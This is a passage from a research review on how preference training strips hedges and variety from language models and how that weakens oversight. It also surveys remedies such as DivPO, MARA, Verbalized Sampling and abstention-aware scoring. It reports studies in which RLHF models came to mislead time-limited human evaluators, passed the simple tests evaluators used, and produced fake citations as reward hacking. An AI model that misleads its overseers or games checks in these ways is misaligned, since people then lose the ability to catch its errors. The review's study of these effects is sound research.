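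The invented gardening model got 40 of 100 questions wrong and wrote "I'm not sure" in 24 of its wrong answers and 6 of its right ones. An overseer with time for 30 checks can look up every hedged answer, which catches 24 errors and misses 16. If training then cuts the errors to 30 but removes the hedges, 30 random checks catch nine errors on average and miss 21. Training would have to cut the errors to fewer than 23 for the overseer to miss fewer than 16 on average.

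Each part of the argument needs its own evidence. Experiments on readers can show whether people check a text more when it expresses doubt. To find out whether signs of error disappear faster than the errors themselves, researchers have to compare the same model before and after preference optimization. To show that misplaced checks let more errors through, they have to give overseers limited time and count the wrong answers the overseers approve.

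### How people decide what to check

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game about capital cities to test how people interpret a model's tone. Twenty-five players saw a question and only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it contained a hedge. They also relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is", so leaving out a hedge had about the same effect as expressing certainty.

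In a longer version, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and got feedback after every round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. If Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Marvin's tone was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but these players made the right choice in only 86% of them. A group that instead saw five hedged right answers recovered to 98%, so overconfidence did more lasting damage than excessive caution.

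The game exaggerates the importance of tone, because Zhou and colleagues picked capitals that few people know. Explanations may not help readers much, even though they provide more information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

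Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the questions did not improve. Most lacked expertise in the subject and had only the model's answer to work with, so learning that it was doubtful didn't tell them the right answer.

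A warning is more useful to someone who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".

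| | Plain AI answers | Half the AI answers hedged | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 64.7% |

People in the hedged group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others, which is direct evidence that hedges affect where people check. But the hedges removed less than half of the harm from wrong answers, since people without the AI still did much better on those questions. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

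People also seem to respond when a chatbot expresses doubt in ordinary use, though the evidence is weaker. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied about 369,000 exchanges from public chatbot logs in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Both reactions were generally more common after answers that expressed uncertainty. Uncertainty was the only feature of an answer that shifted users toward asking rather than disputing, and the effect was small. The logs don't record searches users made elsewhere, and a hard question could prompt both the model's hedge and the user's follow-up.

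### Do the warning signs disappear before the errors?

Some evidence suggests that polished text makes mistakes harder to catch. Raters are biased against hedges, so preference training rewards removing them. Confident errors are far more common in assistants than in their base models, while the total number of errors differs much less. But these studies did not have anyone try to catch the errors.

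Training may also add unwarranted signs of reliability to answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated ones, until they look the references up. In Biswas and Lin's logs, 31.9% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The logs may have lost some of the sources that users saw, and the study didn't compare stages of training, so these figures show an opportunity for misplaced trust but not that preference optimization created it.

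Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the argument more fully in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge models' output from before and after RLHF. They trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

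For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. In all three experiments, approval rose but accuracy barely did.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
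| Passage questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort after RLHF either. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. With the first reward model, they did worse than chance after RLHF.

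Later work has undermined the results on passage questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

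They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer version of Llama, written reasoning before the answer, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passages explains most of the gain. Wen's team defended the original design as realistic because human evaluators also work with limited information. That reasonably describes some rating jobs, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention these limits.

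Chandna and colleagues' rerun shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate when the reward model has access to the source. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether the remaining errors became harder to spot. Suppose evaluators approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original experiment. Before RLHF, 51 of 100 answers would be wrong, and evaluators would approve about 24 of those. Afterward, 28 would be wrong, and they would approve about 20. Evaluators would let fewer errors through in total but catch a much smaller share of them.

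The programming result has held up better, partly because Chandna and colleagues examined it less closely. They found that training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same flaw. But the result is less surprising than it looks, because the model trained on nearly the same check that the evaluators later used. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Any check becomes less informative once training rewards passing it, whether or not the text or code looks more polished.

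### When models check other models

A developer who can't afford enough human overseers might ask several models to check each answer and accept the majority verdict. This works best when the models make different mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures how often copies of one model are wrong on the same questions. It uses pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and compares the Tulu 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO.

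Their measure is the correlation between two copies' errors, ρ. It is 0 when one copy's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's and 1 when both are always wrong together. If every pair among N models has correlation ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as the average from this number of independent models:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For five copies at ρ = 0.56, this gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.56), or about 1.54. The table shows the same calculation for both model sizes.

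| Model | ρ after SFT | ρ after DPO | Five copies are worth, after SFT | Five copies are worth, after DPO | Accuracy, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.54 | 1.19 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 1.25 | 67.9%, 78.1% |

DPO removed about two thirds of what the four extra copies add to the first. But they added little even before DPO, so most of the gap between five copies and five independent opinions was already there. More copies can't close that gap, because N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.80, a thousand copies would be equivalent to 1.25 independent opinions.

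These figures largely reflect the same loss of variety within one model that makes semantic entropy a weaker warning. Less random sampling alone can also raise ρ. When Begin and colleagues lowered the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B's assistant version from 1.0 to 0.3, ρ rose from 0.54 to 0.85.

A low ρ isn't always a good sign either, since models that guess at random have uncorrelated errors but are useless as checkers. The 70B model became ten points more accurate with DPO. A majority vote of five independent models with the SFT version's accuracy would be right about 81% of the time, only slightly more often than a single copy of the DPO version. Real SFT copies aren't independent, so they would do worse. A developer choosing between the two would probably do better with the DPO model, though polling several copies of it would add little.

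Using models from different companies helps somewhat. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40, which makes five models equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found nearly the same correlation, 0.39, among nine larger models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. This study doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization, and models that learned from similar text would share some errors without it.

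When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's overall accuracy. But equally accurate judges who erred independently would have been right in 99.99% of unanimous cases, so an overseer who never checks unanimous verdicts would miss far more errors than if the judges' errors were independent.

Researchers disagree about which model judgments most need a separate check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaces one of seven model judges' votes with the result of a separate verification. It recommends skipping verification when at least five judges agree, because changing one vote can't change the outcome. This follows only if the verification counts as a single vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks risky approvals against sources, because the judges may all have missed the same false claim. If models increasingly share their errors, *JuryProbe*'s approach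 seems better, since it can overturn a confident majority.

### What else can an overseer use?

One counterargument is that polished writing can make errors easier to find. "Your leaves are curling because of uneven watering" makes a single claim that a gardener can test. A rambling answer that mentions heat, viruses and someone else's pepper plants is harder to disprove. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, some participants rejected the AI's answer because it seemed to contradict the pages it linked to. Such contradictions are easier to notice when the answer is a clear yes or no.

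This is a good defense of clarity, but not of every feature that raters like. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations didn't help readers spot errors, and reward models score vague answers highly, which works against clarity. To measure how much clarity helps, researchers would have to keep the errors the same, vary only the writing, and count how many errors people find in a fixed time. None of the experiments described here did this.

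Hedges can also mislead. Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so the hedges appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right. On these figures, randomly placed first-person hedges would reduce overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 69% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These estimates are rough, but recent models' hedges predict errors only slightly better than chance, so adding more hedges of that quality to an accurate model could make its readers less accurate.

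More detailed warnings aren't necessarily better. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without improving their ability to detect errors. When the display showed uncertainty for relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches, apparently using the display as a substitute for checking. Players in Zhou and colleagues' study did learn to use hedges almost perfectly, but only when every hedge marked a wrong answer.

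An overseer can avoid much of this by using signals that don't depend on wording. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues read from GPT-4o and the other models were a much better guide to errors than the judgments of people who read the explanations. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that confidence signals typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, well short of a perfect 1.0. It estimates that a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

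A probe that detects flaws from one model's activations may not work on another model. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had almost perfectly detected planted flaws in another model's programs (AUROC 0.99), but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets this kind of result as showing that the probe failed to transfer, which leaves open whether the new model's activations contain a usable signal. Probes trained on a model's own right and wrong answers have done better.

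Checking an answer's content directly works no matter how confident or fluent the answer is. In the programming experiment, each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. An evaluator with those tests would have caught every program the experiment counted as wrong, whether the model wrote it before or after RLHF. But the people who designed the tests had no time limit, and the evaluators had ten minutes.

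## Can the lost variety be brought back?

An assistant that always blames watering for curled tomato leaves may still explain heat damage well to a gardener who asks about it. In that case, training has changed only the model's default, and a better prompt can recover the other answers. But training might instead weaken the model's ability to give those answers, and then recovering them would require retraining the model.

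### Missing by default, or gone?

Dierking and colleagues looked for both kinds of loss, which they call default collapse and steerability loss. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of the model toward each side.

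The models' default answers changed first. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability faded more slowly. At the start, the models could answer from either side when the prompt described a value and told them to decide by it. Later they gave the trained side's answer regardless of the value described. RLHF and DPO had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. The loss also spread to questions about work and family, which were left out of the training data. When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options, steerability lasted longer but eventually declined too.

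A model that ignores such an instruction might be refusing to follow it, or might be unable to tell which answer fits the value. To find out which, the researchers showed the models both answers and asked which one expressed the value. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed this test, so refusal accounted for only a small share of the loss.

They then took the final Llama checkpoints, which scored near zero on both tests, and fine-tuned them on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that training had made the other perspective hard to elicit but had not erased it. Part of the gain may be simple transfer, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording.

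This training was much more extreme than an ordinary assistant's. In most runs, every example favored the same side of a single value, whereas real post-training mixes many aims. The experiment shows that extreme enough training can remove steerability, but it doesn't show that the assistants people use have lost it.

### Asking for several answers at once

If a model can still produce the other answers, changing the prompt may be enough to get them. Zhang and colleagues built a method called Verbalized Sampling on their theory of typicality bias. It asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. In their example, prompting a model five times with "Tell me a joke about coffee" produces the same pun about a mugging each time. Adding "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" produces five different jokes. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical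 reply to any prompt, and that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

They tested the method on GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open models, drawing 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows average semantic variety out of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
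| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. But a plain request for five answers produced about 60% of that gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes.

Human readers saw a larger gain from the probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories at 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with probabilities. The ratings for poems were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, nearly all of the gain again came from the list.

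The basic method lowers quality somewhat. On a scale where poems typically scored in the low to middle 60s, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the output of two smaller models 4.3 points lower than with a direct request, and that of two larger models 2.7 points lower. When the models reasoned first, the smaller ones lost almost nothing and the larger ones gained 1.6 points. A user can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lowering the threshold increases variety.

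The added variety can make synthetic training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. Training on problems from direct requests lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests from 27.2% to 26.1%, while training on problems from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 32.7%.

They report that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their Olmo 3 study that changes made after training can't repair the loss on their own. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Karouzos and colleagues made reasoning models answer directly, which changes how a model produces its answer but doesn't ask for alternatives.

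Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested the disagreement more directly. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants of many sizes for stories, either directly, after brainstorming ideas, or several at a time with an instruction to vary them. Brainstorming and asking for several varied stories generally increased the variety of characters, places and plots, but no prompt brought an assistant up to the level of its base model. Prompting seems to recover a good part of the lost variety but not all of it, and it helps only people who think to use it.

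### The limits of temperature

Raising the temperature is an even simpler remedy, but it acts on one token at a time and makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones. Suppose that at each step a model gives 99% of its probability to a sensible word and divides the other 1% equally among 1,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 1.4, the unsuitable words' combined share rises from 1% to about 21%.

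*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when the sampling temperature is raised. At the normal temperature, a model trained with DPO wrote a tidy two-sentence story about a Dr. Amelia and her elderly father. At 1.4, the story still began with Dr. Amelia but soon broke down into stray brackets and scraps of code.

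In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people. It named more than 10% of them Astrid, and changing the temperature to get more variety sharply reduced quality. When Springer and colleagues tested ordinary SFT models, higher temperatures also lowered the quality of stories and, past a certain point, stopped adding variety.

### Separate controls for variety and closeness

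The KL penalty does two jobs with one setting. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it discourages answers that the starting model found improbable. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each job its own weight:

maximize E[r(y)] + γ · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy of the model in training, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π₀(y) over the trained model's answers. (The paper writes α where this formula has γ, but α already stands for raters' taste for familiar text.) Setting γ equal to β gives back the ordinary KL penalty. In general, the ideal model is

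π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/γ) · exp(r(y)/γ)

γ, rather than β, now controls how much training amplifies preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the starting model gives both equally often. Under ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1, the target model gives the majority's answer more than 99.9999% of the time. With γ = 1, the target model gives it 80% of the time.

The new objective also reduces the influence of the starting model's biases. In the earlier example, the starting model favored one answer by 99 to 1, but only 30% of raters preferred it. The model trained with the ordinary objective at β = 1 still gave that answer about 98% of the time. The new objective would lower that to about 40% with γ = 1 and β = 0.1.

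However, the starting model's leanings include its tendency to avoid nonsense. At those settings, a garbled text that was a billion times less likely than a sensible one under the starting model would become only about eight times less likely, unless the reward model also gave it a lower score. This may be one reason the method worked best with γ between β and 1.

Slocum and colleagues suggest another reason. Raters in their data disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and some of that disagreement is probably error. Matching the raters' split exactly would preserve their mistakes, while moderate amplification works like a majority vote and removes some of them.

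They report that the method gives more variety at a given quality than DPO does at various temperatures or with three other ways of adjusting how the model samples tokens. On difficult mathematics problems, 30% to 40% of the DPO model's attempts were duplicates, and the new method produced more varied reasoning. Quality still declines as variety increases, but more slowly. In their sample story with γ at twice β, the text stayed coherent, though the doctor's name changed only from Amelia to Alanna.

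### Choosing different winners

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's objective but change how the preference pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt from the model and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO might pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead forms one group of answers with scores near the highest and another with scores near the lowest. The winner is the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group, and the loser is the most common answer in the low-scoring group.

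The setting ρ controls how wide the groups are. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 0.3, any answer scoring at least 7 can be the preferred answer, and any answer scoring at most 3 can be the rejected one. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. The simplest measure of how unusual an answer is uses the model's own probability for it, so training works directly against the answers the model already favors.

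The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to real chatbot requests. GPT-4 judged the results against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length.

| Version | Distinct words in 32 answers | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
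| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

Up to ρ = 0.4, DivPO added variety with no detectable loss of quality, as the small differences in win rate are within the margin of error. At ρ = 0.5, the answers nearly doubled in length and the win rate fell by 11 points. Longer answers tend to contain more distinct words, but between DPO and DivPO at ρ = 0.4, length grew by only 12% while the number of distinct words grew by 46%.

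The paper's best-known result is that DivPO increased "story diversity" by 74.6% over DPO while lowering the reward model's score by 6.4%. In that task, the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title but did not write the story. When Llama turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, DivPO at ρ = 0.1 still gave more variety than DPO at similar quality, and higher values of ρ slightly reduced quality. In the test with invented people, names, birthplaces and jobs were unique in 54% of the valid answers after DivPO and 8.5% after DPO, when both methods trained on newly generated answers throughout.

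### Equal rewards for good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose theory holds that the usual objective often has a narrow target, propose to change the rewards so that the target becomes broad. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the one with the highest probability under the starting model becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets a new reward:

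r_new(y) = r(z) + β · [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The second term is a bonus for rarity. If the starting model gives one good answer 15 times as often as another, the rarer one gets an extra β · log 15, or about 0.27 at β = 0.1. π₀(y) cancels when we put the new reward into the formula for the ideal model, so all good answers get the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

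In a simple test, Qwen2.5-3B received a reward for producing either a 1 or a 2. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The results were less clear on real chatbot requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and again with MARA added under each direction of the KL penalty.

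| Version | Training reward | Score from another reward model | Different answers | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

MARA lost 3% to 5% of the gain in training reward but scored higher on a reward model not used in training. With the forward penalty, it also produced more answers that counted as different. But it restored none of the lost semantic variety, perhaps because its target gives equal weight to exact texts rather than to ideas, so an idea with many possible wordings gets a larger share than an idea with few.

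Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify a mix of perspectives rather than exact texts, such as half individualist and half collectivist answers, and add a penalty for departing from it. The ideal model's mix falls between this target and what RLHF alone would produce. If RLHF alone would give one side 95% of the time and the target is 50%, that side's share falls to about 81% when the added penalty has the same weight as the KL penalty, and to about 57% when it has nine times the weight. Within each side, the relative odds of different answers stay the same. In a preliminary test, training moved the mix on one value closer to its target while raising the reward on another value. The method still requires someone to decide what the right mix is.

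### Rewarding difference directly

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one model to give different answers under six numbered roles. The only addition to the prompt is a line assigning the role, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". In training, all six roles answer the same request, and each answer earns a reward for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets this reward only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on the original model's answers to that request. Without the role line, the model answers normally.

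With step-by-step reasoning switched off, training Qwen3-8B with MoDA raised the effective number of different answers to open-ended requests from 1.8 to 4.4, compared with 2.9 for a version trained with DivPO. In response to 100 requests for a shade of blue, the MoDA version named 40 shades and the original model about 18. Adding role numbers without the training increased variety much less.

The average score on seven tests of general ability rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but more than four fifths of the gain came from two tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The original model did much better on both when it could reason first. With reasoning switched on, the average rose by only one point.

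Quality fell on some of the tasks where the goal was variety. On research hypotheses, the effective number of answers rose from 1.9 to 4.9 and the quality score fell from 4.03 to 3.80. On proposals for future papers, quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96 with almost no gain in variety. With reasoning switched on, variety on NoveltyBench nearly tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The quality threshold was still useful. A version without it, rewarded only for being different, became more varied, but its accuracy collapsed when the prompt included a role.

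The paper's examples also suggest that different answers can still be alike in subtler ways. When asked for a book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

### Keeping the base model's range

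Much of the loss in Olmo 3 came from SFT, before any preference training. Springer and colleagues address that stage with a method that begins in pretraining. They add short tags, such as a topic, a location or character names, to the pretraining documents, so the model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. The example answers in SFT also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It learns to write good answers that fit given tags, and it still chooses tags much as it did after pretraining. When someone later asks for a story, the model first writes varied tags and then a story to match.

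The largest model had 2.5 billion parameters. Its base version scored 8.56 on a measure of variety in stories, and ordinary SFT reduced this to 6.88. The tagged version scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. It averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. The method closed less of the gap in the smaller models, about 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion.

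The method's main drawback is that it needs tagged pretraining. When the researchers used the same SFT procedure on models pretrained without tags, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT, so a developer can't simply apply the method to an existing model. They also did not add preference optimization afterward, and doing so might narrow the choice of tags again.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, describe a method for existing models. They draw answers from both the base model and the assistant, have the assistant rewrite the base model's answers, and filter the results for safety and for following the request. They then use DPO to train the assistant to prefer answers that add something different. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead starts with more pretraining on creative writing, followed by reinforcement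 learning for variety. Because the extra pretraining can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, the method applies only part of the resulting change to the model's weights.

### Different words, same story

A remedy can raise a diversity score without making stories more varied in ways readers care about. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 paper, found that models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data implicitly favor certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this bias.

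This fits the way the remedies work. DivPO selects answers that are improbable or contain rare words, and MoDA rewards distance between embeddings. Neither method directly rewards variety in how a story begins or how its mood develops. If a model set six stories in different places, such as a bakery and a submarine, but opened each with somebody waking up and ended each with a reconciliation, both methods would probably treat them as varied. Li and colleagues make the related criticism in *Narrative Flattening* that work based on words and embeddings doesn't specify which features of a narrative are worth preserving.

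A developer could add a reward for varied story arcs and openings, but other features, such as dialogue or point of view, might then become more uniform without anyone noticing. If the model instead learns to imitate a large body of varied human writing, the developer doesn't have to list every feature in advance.

### Matching the variety of human answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested that kind of imitation on survey answers and computer programs. They trained a model on human answers with SFT, then divided the rate at which two of the model's answers to the same question match by the rate for two people's answers. If the model's answers match 60% of the time and people's match 30% of the time, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people.

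Four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families received questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of the kind of person answering. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio for all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey.

Training on too few examples can move a model further from human variety. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to human variety, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before coming back down. On programming problems, the two Qwen models began with more structural variety than human programmers, and the two Gemma models began with less. Training on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

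These results are compatible with the large losses in Olmo 3 at SFT, where the training examples came from other models instead of thousands of people. In a controlled test by Springer and colleagues, models trained on stories with fewer topics also wrote about fewer topics, even though the number of training examples stayed about the same.

A model can have the right amount of variety and still give answers in the wrong proportions. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% no, a model that answers no 70% of the time has a ratio of exactly 1. The method also needs a large sample of human answers to the same kind of question. Surveys and programming sites provide these, but a developer who wants more varied advice about tomato leaves would first have to collect a few thousand good answers from gardeners.

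## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is?

Exam-style grading, like raters who dislike hedges, rewards a model for sounding surer than it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

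For example, Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Changing the exam

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first replies "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 10 right. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives the second model 70 points and the first 60, even though the second gave 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of scoring. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

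Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to earn p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guesser's score falls to 40 and the other model keeps its 60. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper lists two, but its formula gives three). They want the established benchmarks to adopt this scoring because a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence compared with the leaderboards that developers compete on.

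Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt may do little to change a model that has already learned to guess. The models in *Honesty over Accuracy* almost never abstained, even when the prompt set the penalty at 100 points. Training probably has to apply the penalty too, but a crude penalty can make models abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models often ended up abstaining on every question.

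A model that is right 30% of the time early in training averages −0.4 points per question if it always answers and 0 if it never does. Until it can tell easy questions from hard ones, it scores higher by never answering, so it could stop answering and get no more practice. This may be avoidable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

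### A penalty that makes honesty pay

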